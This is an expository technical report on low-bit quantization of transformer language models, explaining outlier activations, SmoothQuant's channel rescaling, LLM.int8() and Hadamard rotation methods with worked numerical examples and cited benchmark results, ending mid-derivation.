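# Smoothing and rotating outlier activations for low-bit transformer quantization, and what this shows about privileged bases

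## What are outlier activations, and why do they spoil low-bit quantization?

Quantization rounds the numbers inside a neural network to a small set of values that can be stored in few bits and, where the hardware allows it, multiplied in that form. Trained language models normally use 16-bit floating point (FP16). An 8-bit integer (INT8) takes half the memory and has 256 possible values, while a 4-bit integer (INT4) takes a quarter and has 16. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs at least 350 gigabytes in FP16, according to *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a well-known method of rescaling activations before rounding them. Quantization can also speed up arithmetic. For NVIDIA's Turing graphics processors, *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (Wu, Judd and colleagues, 2020) lists INT8 at twice the throughput of FP16 and INT4 at four times.

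Weights stay fixed after training, while activations are the values a model computes for a given input. The label W8A8 means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and W4A4KV4 means 4 bits for weights, activations and the key-value cache, which stores attention data for earlier tokens. Rounding the weights alone saves memory, but integer multiplication requires rounding the activations to integers too. This is difficult because a handful of activations are far larger than all the others.

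### Vectors inside a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of d numbers. In the open model LLaMA2-7B, d is 4,096. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each token separately. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. In this report, coordinate, dimension and channel all mean one of its d positions.

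Most of the arithmetic inside the blocks happens in linear layers of the form Y = XW. The activation matrix X has one row per token and one column per input channel. The weight matrix W has one row per input channel and one column per output channel. A single entry of the output is

Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik W_kj

with i for the token, j for the output channel and k for the input channel. The sum runs over k, a detail that turns out to decide which quantization schemes are fast.

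Between the residual stream and each block sits a normalization step. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use RMSNorm, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, define it as

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σ_i x_i²)

and g_i is a learned gain for coordinate i. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.) All coordinates of a token share the same divisor. Apart from the gains, a coordinate a hundred times larger than its neighbours before the division is still a hundred times larger after it, so normalization does not get rid of outliers.

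A basis is a choice of axes, and a vector's d coordinates are its components along those axes. A rotation multiplies the vector by an orthogonal matrix, one whose transpose is its inverse. This changes the coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. Reflections also count as rotations here. For example, a rotation can turn (5, 0) into (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, but the largest coordinate drops from 5 to 4.

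Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) computes kurtosis over the d coordinates of each token's vector, treating them as d draws from a single distribution, and then averages over many tokens. A single outlier can raise a vector's kurtosis from about 3 to about 2,000, as happens when 4,095 coordinates follow a standard Gaussian and one more has the value 100.

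### Rounding when one value is large

Symmetric quantization with N bits looks up the largest absolute value in a group of numbers and derives a step size from it:

Δ = max|x| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

Each number x becomes the integer nearest to x/Δ, and multiplying that integer by Δ gives an approximation of x. The integers run from −127 to 127 with 8 bits and from −7 to 7 with 4 bits. One of the 16 possible 4-bit values goes unused to keep the grid symmetric.

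Suppose four activations, x = (70, 1, −2, 1.5), are rounded to INT4. The step is 70/7 = 10, so that the largest activation maps to 7. Dividing by the step gives 7, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.15, which round to 7, 0, 0 and 0, so the restored vector is (70, 0, 0, 0). The large value is preserved exactly, but the other three lose both their size and their sign, along with whatever the model had stored in them. The squared error is still small, at 1² + 2² + 1.5² = 7.25, compared with about 4,907 for the squared length of x.

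Without the 70, the same three small values would have a step of 2/7 and a squared error of about 0.026, nearly 300 times less. In INT8, the full vector has a step of about 0.55 and a squared error of about 0.08, so an outlier of this size does modest damage at 8 bits but rounds the small values to zero at 4. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025) point out in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* that rounding errors spread evenly over a step have variance Δ²/12. Since Δ is proportional to the largest value, doubling the outlier then quadruples the expected squared error of the other values.

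Clipping everything at 2 preserves the small values but turns the 70 into a 2, for a squared error of 4,624. *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021) describes this problem in BERT, an early transformer for language tasks, where a wide range gives high rounding error, a narrow one gives high clipping error, and the values are so uneven that no setting in between is good. Clipping the outliers is harmful because models use them and degrade badly without them.

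### Which numbers share a scale

Quantization schemes differ in how many numbers share one step size, or scale. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for the entire activation matrix X, per-token quantization uses one for each row, and per-channel quantization uses one for each column. The term "per-channel" is used differently for weights, where it usually means one scale per output channel and adds little computation. For activations it means one scale per input channel, which adds more.

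The reason lies in the sum over k. Write each activation as a scale times an integer, X_ik ≈ a · P_ik, and each weight likewise, W_kj ≈ b · Q_kj. Suppose a depends only on the token i and b only on the output channel j. Both then come out of the sum:

Y_ij ≈ a_i b_j Σ_k P_ik Q_kj

Everything under the summation sign is an integer, and the hardware applies the two scales once, at the end. Now give each input channel of the activations its own scale a_k:

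Y_ij ≈ b_j Σ_k a_k P_ik Q_kj

The factor a_k changes from term to term, so it cannot be factored out of the sum. The processor would have to rescale every product before adding it to the total, which defeats the purpose of integer arithmetic. Wu and colleagues derive the general rule that the scales must not depend on k. In 2020 they also considered only per-tensor scales practical for activations, because the tokens are known only at run time and their scales cannot be computed in advance. Later systems compute per-token scales at run time despite the extra computation.

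Per-channel scales are mathematically possible but slow. Xiao and colleagues explain that fast matrix-multiplication routines depend on an unbroken run of high-throughput instructions, which slower conversions would interrupt. As a compromise, Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that groups of channels share a scale, which reduces the number of rescalings from d to the number of groups.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

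An outlier dimension is a channel whose activations are much larger than those of other channels for most tokens. In the input to one linear layer of OPT-13B, one of Meta's open models, Xiao and colleagues found a few channels with magnitudes above 70. They estimated that outliers in general are roughly 100 times larger than most other values. The large channels are large for every token, with little variation. If all channels share one INT8 scale, a channel whose maximum is a hundredth of the overall maximum can use only two or three of the 256 grid values, so its effective precision is between one and two bits instead of eight.

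Massive activations are a different phenomenon. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Under what they call a loose definition, a massive activation is a single value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state (the residual-stream vectors of all tokens at one layer). In the LLaMA2-7B example they plot, at most four of about 40,000 values qualify. The largest value they list for that model is 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The model's massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, but only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they reach 7,100 and also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

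Outlier dimensions and massive activations are easy to confuse because both occupy fixed coordinates. Sun and colleagues used an established criterion to search for outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and found 10 and 25 respectively. None of these coordinates held massive activations. This evidence comes from only two models in one family, but the distinction matters in practice, because an outlier dimension coarsens the quantization grid for nearly every token, while a massive activation ruins only its own token if each token has its own scale. Not every paper keeps the terms apart. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls massive activations pervasive and defines them by hidden channels of exceptional magnitude, without reference to tokens.

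Outlier dimensions and massive activations also appear at different places in the network. In LLaMA2-7B, Czakó and colleagues found outlier dimensions mainly at the inputs to the attention projections and to the first linear layers of the FFN. Massive activations appeared almost exclusively at the input to the FFN's last linear layer, the down projection, where they exceeded 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers of the model. RMSNorm explains part of this pattern. Before the gains are applied, it limits each coordinate's magnitude to √d, which is 64 when d is 4,096, so a massive activation in the residual stream is much smaller when it reaches the next block. LLaMA2 doesn't normalize the input to the down projection in this way. Values in the residual stream can exceed the range of even a 16-bit format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations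 in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded the float16 maximum of about 65,500 and became infinities.

### From BERT to LLM.int8()

Two groups described the fixed-coordinate outliers in 2021. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (*BERT Busters*, 2021) found them while testing how much of a model they could delete. In BERT-base, two of the 768 output dimensions, 308 and 381, had abnormally large normalization parameters in layer after layer. Other BERT-family models also had such dimensions, and GPT-2 showed a similar effect.

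Bondarenko and colleagues quantized BERT's weights and activations separately and found that quantizing the activations caused the drop in performance. At full 32-bit precision, BERT averaged 83.06 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. It scored 83.23 with 8-bit weights and full-precision activations, but 70.25 with full-precision weights and 8-bit activations. They then left the residual sums after the feed-forward networks at full precision and quantized all other activations. This raised accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 42.67 to 82.56, compared with 84.91 without any quantization. Almost all of the loss came from the residual stream, where a few coordinates were consistently responsible for the outliers.

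In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in models much larger than BERT-base, with up to 175 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in just 6 dimensions. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. Ordinary INT8 methods began to fail at the same scale.

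The same outliers grow smoothly when plotted against perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. How suddenly they seem to appear also depends on the definition of an outlier. Dettmers and colleagues tuned their thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would show exactly one outlier dimension. Elhage and colleagues counted any coordinate that ever exceeded 6, and found 20 to 60 of them among the 1,280 in a typical layer of a model with only 200 million parameters. *LLM.int8()* reports outliers up to 20 times as large as the other dimensions, while *SmoothQuant* reports outliers about 100 times as large as most values. These figures need not conflict, because the papers looked at different models and compared against different baselines.

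LLM.int8() leaves the outliers unquantized. For each matrix multiplication, it multiplies the columns of X that contain any value above 6 by the matching rows of W in 16-bit floating point. It multiplies the remaining columns, which hold more than 99.9% of the values, in INT8, with one scale per token and one per output channel. It then adds the two results. The division itself introduces no error, because a sum over k can be split into two sums over different k. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, no more than 7 dimensions needed 16-bit multiplication, which added about 0.1% to memory use.

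Keeping the outlier columns in 16-bit gave a 13-billion-parameter model a perplexity of 12.45, the same as at 32 bits. With a single INT8 scale per tensor, its perplexity was 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of a model half its size quantized the same way. Separate scales for tokens and output channels lowered it only to 16.48. The mixed-precision method can run slower than plain FP16 on models below 6.7 billion parameters, although Dettmers and colleagues report about a twofold speedup for matrices of the size found in 175-billion-parameter models. Xiao and colleagues object that splitting the computation between two number formats is hard to implement efficiently on accelerators. The method also leaves the outliers in place, and work on removing them has continued. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), for instance, looks to architectures without residual connections.

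### The test on OPT models

Xiao and colleagues showed that the failure comes from the choice of scales. They quantized the activations of five OPT models to INT8 with three kinds of scale and averaged accuracy over WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and LAMBADA. The per-channel column comes from a simulation that reproduces the rounding but not the speed of integer hardware.

| Model | No quantization (FP16) | One scale per tensor | One scale per token | One scale per channel (simulated) |
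|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 64.9% | 39.9% | 42.5% | 64.8% |
| OPT-13B | 65.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% | 65.6% |
| OPT-30B | 67.9% | 32.8% | 33.1% | 68.0% |
| OPT-66B | 69.5% | 33.1% | 32.9% | 69.4% |
| OPT-175B | 71.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 71.4% |

Two of the tests have two answer choices, one has four, and LAMBADA requires predicting the missing last word of a passage, which a random guess would almost never get right. Random guessing would therefore average about 31%. OPT-175B quantized to 8 bits with per-token scales averages 31.7%, so it has lost essentially all the ability these tests measure, even though rounding at 8 bits is still fairly fine.

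Per-token scales hardly help because the outlier dimensions are large in every token, so they set the step for each row of X just as they do for the whole matrix. Per-channel scales separate each outlier dimension from the others, and because the values within it are similarly large, the loss shrinks to a few tenths of a point at most. Eight bits are therefore enough for these activations, provided that large and small channels do not share a grid. Fast integer multiplication does not allow a separate scale for each input channel, so SmoothQuant rescales the channels beforehand.

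Czakó and colleagues found a similar dependence at 4 bits in LLaMA2-7B. Excluding four modules with extreme values, a layer's output error correlated at more than 0.97 with the variance of its channel magnitudes. Their sample was a single text of 128 tokens, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the strong correlation fits the OPT results.

### Why single coordinates?

A basis is privileged when its axes are special to the model because of the architecture, the statistics the model has learned, or what the model does with them. Inside an FFN, the architecture alone is enough. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes those axes different from any others.

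No such function acts on the residual stream. Each block takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged. The gains in RMSNorm do act on each coordinate separately, but one can multiply them into the next weight matrix, which leaves only a division by the vector's length, up to a constant. Nothing in the equations distinguishes the residual coordinates from each other or from any other direction.

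On that view, Elhage and colleagues reason, a large feature should point in an arbitrary direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate. With d = 4,096, a feature of length 70 would add roughly 1 to every coordinate, and no channel would stand out. In trained models, however, the large values are concentrated in a few coordinates. Their positions seem to be an accident of the training run, because Kovaleva and colleagues compared two published copies of BERT-base with the same configuration and found the outliers at different positions, with different signs. But in both copies the outliers lay along coordinate axes, which the symmetry of the equations does not explain.

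## How does SmoothQuant move the difficulty from activations to weights?

SmoothQuant keeps one activation scale per token or per tensor, as fast hardware requires, and makes the channels more alike before rounding. It shrinks the large activation channels and enlarges the matching weights by the same factor, so the layer's output stays the same. The method relies on weights having precision to spare. Xiao and colleagues found that weight magnitudes vary little, and earlier work had rounded weights to 8 and even 4 bits without hurting accuracy.

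### Rescaling the channels

Choose a positive number s_j for each input channel j. Divide column j of X by s_j and multiply row j of W by s_j. Every term of the sum then contains both factors, and they cancel:

Y_ij = Σ_k (X_ik / s_k)(s_k W_kj) = Σ_k X_ik W_kj

With diag(s) for the matrix that has the numbers s_j on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the same identity reads

Y = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) W)

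The equality holds for any s until rounding introduces errors, and a good s keeps those errors small. SmoothQuant multiplies s_k into the weights before rounding them, so the hardware never has to apply s_k inside the sum.

One could set s_j = max|X_j|, the largest activation in column j. Every activation channel would then have a maximum of 1, but all the unevenness would move into the weights. Setting s_j = 1/max|W_j|, where W_j is row j of W, does the reverse. Xiao and colleagues found that both choices hurt accuracy, and settled on a rule in between:

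s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

SmoothQuant calls α, a number between 0 and 1, the migration strength. If A_j is the largest activation in channel j and B_j is the largest weight, smoothing changes these maxima to (A_j B_j)^(1−α) and (A_j B_j)^α, respectively. With α = 0.5, both equal √(A_j B_j).

Scaling leaves the product of channel j's activation and weight maxima, A_j B_j, unchanged for any α. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of such methods, derives the limits of all per-channel scaling from this fact. Scaling can move a channel's range from the activations to the weights but cannot eliminate it.

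### An example at 8 and 4 bits

For example, activations might reach 64 in an outlier channel and 1 in an ordinary channel, while the weights of both reach 0.25. With α = 0.5, s_j is √(64/0.25) = 16 for the outlier channel and √(1/0.25) = 2 for the ordinary one.

| | Outlier channel | Ordinary channel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activation before smoothing | 64 | 1 | 64:1 |
| Largest weight before smoothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1:1 |
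| Largest activation after smoothing | 4 | 0.5 | 8:1 |
| Largest weight after smoothing | 4 | 0.5 | 8:1 |

With 8 bits, the step Δ is 1/127 of the largest value. Before smoothing, the activation step was 64/127, or about 0.5, and the ordinary channel reached only two steps from zero. After smoothing, the step is 4/127, or about 0.03, and the channel reaches about 16 steps, which gives it 33 grid values. The typical rounding error, Δ/√12, falls from about 15% of the channel's maximum to under 2%. In exchange, the ordinary weights now reach only 16 steps instead of 127, which is enough in practice.

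With 4 bits, the step is about 0.57, a seventh of the largest value. The ordinary channel's largest value is only 0.875 of a step in both the activations and the weights, so its values can round only to −1, 0 or 1, and any value smaller in magnitude than 57% of the channel's maximum becomes 0. Without smoothing, the ordinary activations would all have become 0, but the weights would have had all seven steps.

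Changing α does not help. Let r be the ratio of the outlier channel's activation maximum to the ordinary channel's, here 64, and let L be the number of steps on each side of zero. If the weight maxima start out equal, the ordinary channel reaches L/r^(1−α) steps in the activations and L/r^α steps in the weights. Their product is L²/r for every α. At 8 bits this is 127²/64, or about 252, which allows roughly 16 steps for each if they are split evenly. At 4 bits it is 7²/64, which is less than 1, so either the activations or the weights must get less than one step.

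### Calibration and folding

Unlike the weights, which are available in advance, the largest activation in each channel depends on the text. Xiao and colleagues estimated these maxima once, from 512 random sentences in the Pile, a large collection of training text, then used the same smoothed model for every test. They chose α with a quick grid search on a subset of the Pile's validation data.

Calibration works only because the outliers sit in fixed coordinates. Suppose each token instead had one value of 64 in a coordinate that changed from token to token. Over enough calibration text, every channel would reach 64, and with equal weight maxima, every s_j would be 16. Dividing all channels by the same number would not help, because the quantization step would shrink in proportion and each token would keep its ratio of 64:1. The success of SmoothQuant is therefore evidence that outliers stay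 in particular coordinates across tokens.

Dividing the activations at run time would add an extra operation. When the activations come from an RMSNorm layer, replacing its gain g_j with g_j/s_j avoids this, because the layer then outputs activations that are already smooth. The root mean square that RMSNorm divides by stays the same, because RMSNorm computes it before applying the gains. The residual stream also keeps its outliers, since only the copy that enters the block passes through the gains.

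All matrices that take the same normalized vector as input must share one s. In the feed-forward block of a Llama model, these are the gate and up projections. The block applies a nonlinear function to the gate projection's output, multiplies the result elementwise by the up projection's output, and passes the product to the down projection. *SmoothQuant+* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) smooths the down projection's input by dividing the up projection's weights by s. Dividing the gate projection's weights would not work, because shrinking a nonlinear function's input does not generally shrink its output by the same factor.

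### Results at 8 bits

Xiao and colleagues tested three versions of SmoothQuant, which all use one scale for each weight matrix but set the activation scales differently. The finest-grained version computes one scale per token at run time, the next computes one per tensor at run time, and the fastest uses one per tensor fixed during calibration. The scores below are averages over four tests, with a different set for GLM-130B.

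| Model | FP16 | W8A8 without smoothing | Smoothed, per token | Smoothed, per tensor | Smoothed, per tensor, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 71.6% | 32.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| BLOOM-176B | 68.2% | 64.2% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| GLM-130B | 73.8% | 26.9% | 73.7% | 72.5% | 72.8% |

For OPT-175B, even the fastest version of SmoothQuant recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to rounding. The model's perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, is 11.17, compared with 10.99 in FP16 and 93,080 for 8-bit rounding without smoothing. BLOOM-176B loses 0.8 points of accuracy with activation scales fixed in advance. Xiao and colleagues attribute this loss to a mismatch between the calibration text and the test text, a problem that becomes much worse at 4 bits.

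For OPT-175B, α works well between 0.4 and 0.6. Below that range the activations remain hard to round, and above it the weights become hard to round. Xiao and colleagues used 0.5 for all OPT and BLOOM models. They used 0.75 for GLM-130B because about 30% of its activations are outliers. In the example above, α = 0.75 would reduce the activation ratio to about 2.8:1 and raise the weight ratio to about 23:1.

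However, the best α cannot depend only on how severe the outliers are. LLaMA models generally have milder outliers than OPT and BLOOM, yet Xiao and colleagues used values between 0.8 and 0.9 for the LLaMA and Llama-2 models they tested. With α = 0.85, the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B rose only from 5.474 to 5.515. In practice, α is tuned for each new model.

SmoothQuant speeds up inference, but by less than INT8's doubled arithmetic rate would suggest. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, OPT-30B took 343 milliseconds to process four sequences of 256 tokens in FP16. The fastest version of SmoothQuant took 228 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.51 times, while LLM.int8() took 388 milliseconds, longer than FP16. Peak memory use fell by a factor of up to 1.96. These timings come from PyTorch code. In FasterTransformer, an inference library that was already much faster, the speedup reached 1.56 times.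 Generating text one token at a time sped up by at most 1.42 times.

For very large models, memory matters more than speed. MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, kept its average accuracy of 73.1% in INT8. Its memory use fell from 1,040 to 527 gigabytes for sequences of 128 tokens, so it could run on 8 GPUs instead of 16. Each batch took slightly longer, 253 milliseconds instead of 232.

### Why it fails at 4 bits

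*QuaRot* (2024), which introduced one of the rotation methods, reports a perplexity of 83.12 for LLaMA2-7B with 4-bit SmoothQuant, compared with 5.47 without quantization. For LLaMA2-13B, the figures are 35.88 and 4.88. A perplexity of 83 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 83 equally likely tokens.

The SmoothQuant figures come from *OmniQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used one scale per token and one per output channel. *OmniQuant* also tested the first-generation LLaMA-7B on six tasks. Average accuracy was 64.1% in FP16. With SmoothQuant, it was 62.8% at W6A6 but 38.4% at W4A4, close to the 37.5% expected from guessing. The sharp drop between 6 and 4 bits fits the worked example, since with 6 bits the ordinary channel still reaches about four of the 31 steps on each side of zero.

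*Rotated Runtime Smooth* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for the failure. One is that moving difficulty to the weights leaves both matrices too uneven for a 4-bit grid. Another is that s_j is set from calibration text, so if a channel is larger in the current text, its s_j is too small to smooth it.

The remaining reason is that some outliers do not persist in one channel. Yi and colleagues use the term spike outliers for extreme values at isolated tokens, which correspond to the massive activations of the previous section. Suppose a channel normally reaches 1 but has a value of 1,024 at a single token, again with weights up to 0.25. The rule sets s_j = √(1,024/0.25) = 64 for the entire channel. At every other token, the channel now reaches only 1/64, or about 0.016, while ordinary channels reach 0.5. If 0.5 is the largest value in such a token, its 4-bit step is about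 0.07, so the channel's value rounds to zero. Yi and colleagues call these lost values victims. They matter as much as before, because the matching weights have been multiplied by 64 to compensate.

This happens mostly at the down projection, where massive activations are concentrated. Yi and colleagues found spikes there of about 1,000 times the median in LLaMA3-8B. Jokar notes that a scale large enough to shrink such a spike creates an equally extreme outlier in the weights, so smoothing this layer can make quantization worse.

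Yi and colleagues also tested a remedy, Runtime Smooth, which computes s_j from the text the model is currently processing and leaves the weights unchanged. When they rounded only the activations of LLaMA3-8B to 4 bits, run-time scales lowered perplexity from about 400 to 10.9. When they also rounded the weights to 4 bits, run-time scales helped only if the outliers stayed out of the weights, which gave a perplexity of 10.47, compared with about 800 for SmoothQuant and 6.13 without quantization.

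These results require a separate run-time scale for every input channel, which is slow. For speed, Yi and colleagues sort the channels by size and let groups of 128 share a scale. On LLaMA3.1-8B, this grouping raises perplexity from 10.39 to 51.63. Rotating the activations before smoothing them lowers perplexity to 8.12.

### Better scales

Later methods kept the identity and changed how they choose s. OmniQuant learns the scales and an offset for each channel by gradient descent. It starts from SmoothQuant's values and adjusts them one transformer block at a time, so that the quantized block's output stays close to the original. It also learns where to clip the weights. With this method, Shao and colleagues raised the W4A4 accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 38.4% to 52.7%, still more than 11 points below FP16. They left out the down projection because they suspected that its sparse inputs made the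 gradients unstable.

*Trainable Smooth-Rotation Transforms with Learned Channel Scales for LLM Quantization* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2026) calculates s_j from a high quantile of each channel's activations, a value that only a small share of them exceed, instead of from the largest activation. This prevents a few extreme tokens from determining s_j. The paper tests the change on the down projections of LLaMA-3.2-1B at W4A4, using SmoothRot, which smooths the activations and then rotates them.

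Across five selected layers, changing α alone brought no improvement over 0.5. A quantile of about 0.994, which ignores the largest 0.6% of values in each channel, reduced the mean output error by 11.1%. Tuning α and the quantile together reduced it by 12.0%, and learning the scales reduced it by 18.4%. Rounding has no useful gradient, so Czakó and colleagues ignored it when computing gradients to learn the scales. Learned scales reduced the mean error by 19.9% when applied to all 16 down projections.

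The experiments support the diagnosis that scales based on maxima move too much of the range into the weights. Compared with rotation alone, smoothing with these scales reduced the error in the 5 layers with the most extreme values but increased it in the other 11. Learned scales gave a lower error than both methods in every layer. Two training runs with different starting points produced scales of very different size but with nearly the same relative pattern across channels (correlation 0.98). The size can differ because multiplying every s_j by the same constant changes both step sizes in proportion and leaves the rounding unchanged. The experiments covered only one small model and one dataset, and they measured the error of single layers, not perplexity.

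### Smoothing as a first step

Smoothing can also help when only the weights are quantized to 4 bits. Each weight's rounding error is multiplied by an activation, so errors in the weight rows that multiply outlier channels add the most error to the output. Smoothing shrinks the outlier activations and enlarges the weights in those rows, but the weights' rounding errors grow by a smaller factor than the activations shrink, as long as the enlarged weights do not set the scale of their quantization group.

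Pan and colleagues used this in SmoothQuant+, with one scale for each group of 128 weights. Their smoothed Code Llama-34B solved 53.05% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 46.34% for plain 4-bit rounding and 51.22% for FP16. However, it solved only 3 more of the 164 problems than FP16, and they had calibrated it on the descriptions of these same problems. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the calibration text.

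When activations are also rounded to 4 bits, recent systems combine smoothing with other techniques. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing with α = 0.5 before rounding to a 4-bit floating-point format on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Its main technique represents each activation matrix as the sum of two sparse matrices. On Qwen3.5-4B-Base, smoothing lowered perplexity only from 8.58 to 8.53, compared with 8.05 without quantization. The gain is probably small because each block of 32 values already has its own scale, so an outlier makes rounding coarser only within its own block.

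Chen, Shi and Liu (2026), in *W4A4 Quantization for Inference on Wan2.2-I2V-A14B*, smooth the feed-forward layers of a video generator with α between 0.5 and 0.7. They then use 16 bits for the few channels that are still too large, much as LLM.int8() does. Their model scored between 3.5% below and 0.4% above the 16-bit original on five measures of video quality. They report no results for smoothing alone, so it is unclear how much of this is due to smoothing. The 4-bit baseline they list for comparison is exactly 5.0% below the original on all five measures, which is hard to believe if each was measured separately.

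Other methods learn scalings and rotations together. *OstQuant* (2025) places four pairs of a diagonal scaling and an orthogonal matrix in each transformer block. The scaling evens out differences between channels, while the rotation can spread a large value in one channel over many others, which no scaling can do.

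## Why does rotating numbers make them easier to round?

A rotation keeps a vector's length, so the squares of its coordinates add up to the same total, but it can change how that total is divided among the coordinates. If a vector with d coordinates has a single nonzero value m, multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have size 1/√d makes every coordinate either m/√d or −m/√d. With d = 4,096, a single value of 100 becomes 4,096 values, each about 1.56 or −1.56.

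Smaller extremes allow a smaller quantization step. Undoing the rotation after rounding does not enlarge the error, because the inverse rotation preserves the length of the error vector too. A linear layer does not even need this last step. For any rotation R,

Y = XW = (XR)(RᵀW)

so rotated activations and matching rotated weights give the original output.

### Hadamard matrices

A Hadamard matrix contains only the entries 1 and −1, and its rows are at right angles to each other. Dividing it by √d makes it orthogonal. The usual construction starts from the number 1 and doubles the size at each step:

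R₁ = (1), R₂ₙ = (1/√2) · [[Rₙ, Rₙ], [Rₙ, −Rₙ]]

Two steps give the 4 by 4 matrix whose rows are ½ times (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

The same recursion makes multiplication fast. Multiplying a vector by R₂ₙ means splitting it into halves u and v, computing u + v and u − v, and multiplying each by Rₙ in the same way. A vector of length d needs log₂ d rounds of d additions or subtractions, plus one scaling at the end. For d = 4,096, this takes 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 additions or subtractions, whereas a general rotation matrix requires about 16.8 million multiplications.

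Doubling produces only Hadamard matrices whose sizes are powers of 2. For other sizes, *QuaRot* writes d as a power of 2 times a smaller number that has a known Hadamard matrix, and combines the two matrices. The feed-forward blocks of Llama 2 70B, for example, have 28,672 = 1,024 × 28 channels.

### A worked example

In the first section, INT4 rounding turned the vector x = (70, 1, −2, 1.5) into (70, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 7.25. To rotate it first, add and subtract its halves, which gives (68, 2.5, 72, −0.5). Then do the same within each half to get (70.5, 65.5, 71.5, 72.5), and divide by 2:

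(35.25, 32.75, 35.75, 36.25)

The largest value has dropped by almost half, and the INT4 step falls from 10 to 36.25/7, or about 5.18. Measured in steps, the coordinates are 6.81, 6.32, 6.90 and 7, which round to 7, 6, 7 and 7. Multiplying by the step gives (36.25, 31.07, 36.25, 36.25). This Hadamard matrix is its own inverse, so applying it again rotates the vector back:

(69.91, 2.59, −2.59, 2.59)

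The squared error is now about 4.07. The three small values have recovered their signs, though not their different sizes.

Part of this improvement is luck, because four coordinates are too few to spread an outlier of this size thinly enough. If rounding errors were distributed evenly over a step of 5.18, the squared error would average 5.18²/12 per coordinate, or about 8.9 in total across the four coordinates, which is worse than not rotating.

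In a long vector, the gain from rotation no longer depends on chance. Suppose 4,095 coordinates follow a standard Gaussian and one more has the value 100. Without rotation, the 4-bit step is about 14, so every ordinary value rounds to zero and the total squared error is about 4,095. After a Hadamard rotation, the outlier shifts each coordinate by only 1.56, and the largest coordinate typically has a magnitude of about 5.2. The step is then about 0.74 and the total squared error is about 190, less than a twentieth of the error without rotation.

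### The reverse case and random signs

Rotation can also create spikes, because the inverse of a rotation that flattens a spike turns the flat vector back into one. The Hadamard matrix sends (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 0, 0), and it sends a vector of 4,096 ones to a vector with one entry of 64 and zeros elsewhere. This can make rounding worse. Rounding the vector (35.25, 32.75, 35.75, 36.25) directly gives a squared error of 4.07. Rotating it first produces (70, 1, −2, 1.5), and the error rises to 7.25.

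The usual remedy is to flip the sign of each coordinate at random before applying the Hadamard matrix, which is called the randomized Hadamard transform. The signs are chosen once and then kept fixed, so the transform is still a rotation and can be inverted. The all-ones vector now becomes a spike only if the signs match a row of the matrix or its negative. With d coordinates, 2d of the 2^d possible sign patterns do. The probability is therefore one half with four coordinates, but 2^−4083 with 4,096.

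To spread out a large value, a matrix must mix many inputs into every output, and a random orthogonal matrix doesn't always do this. Jokar gives the example of a matrix that shuffles the coordinates at random and flips some signs. It is orthogonal, but it leaves the largest magnitude unchanged.

### Why the result looks Gaussian

Each coordinate after a randomized Hadamard transform is a sum of d terms with independent random signs:

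y_i = Σ_j ε_j R_ij x_j

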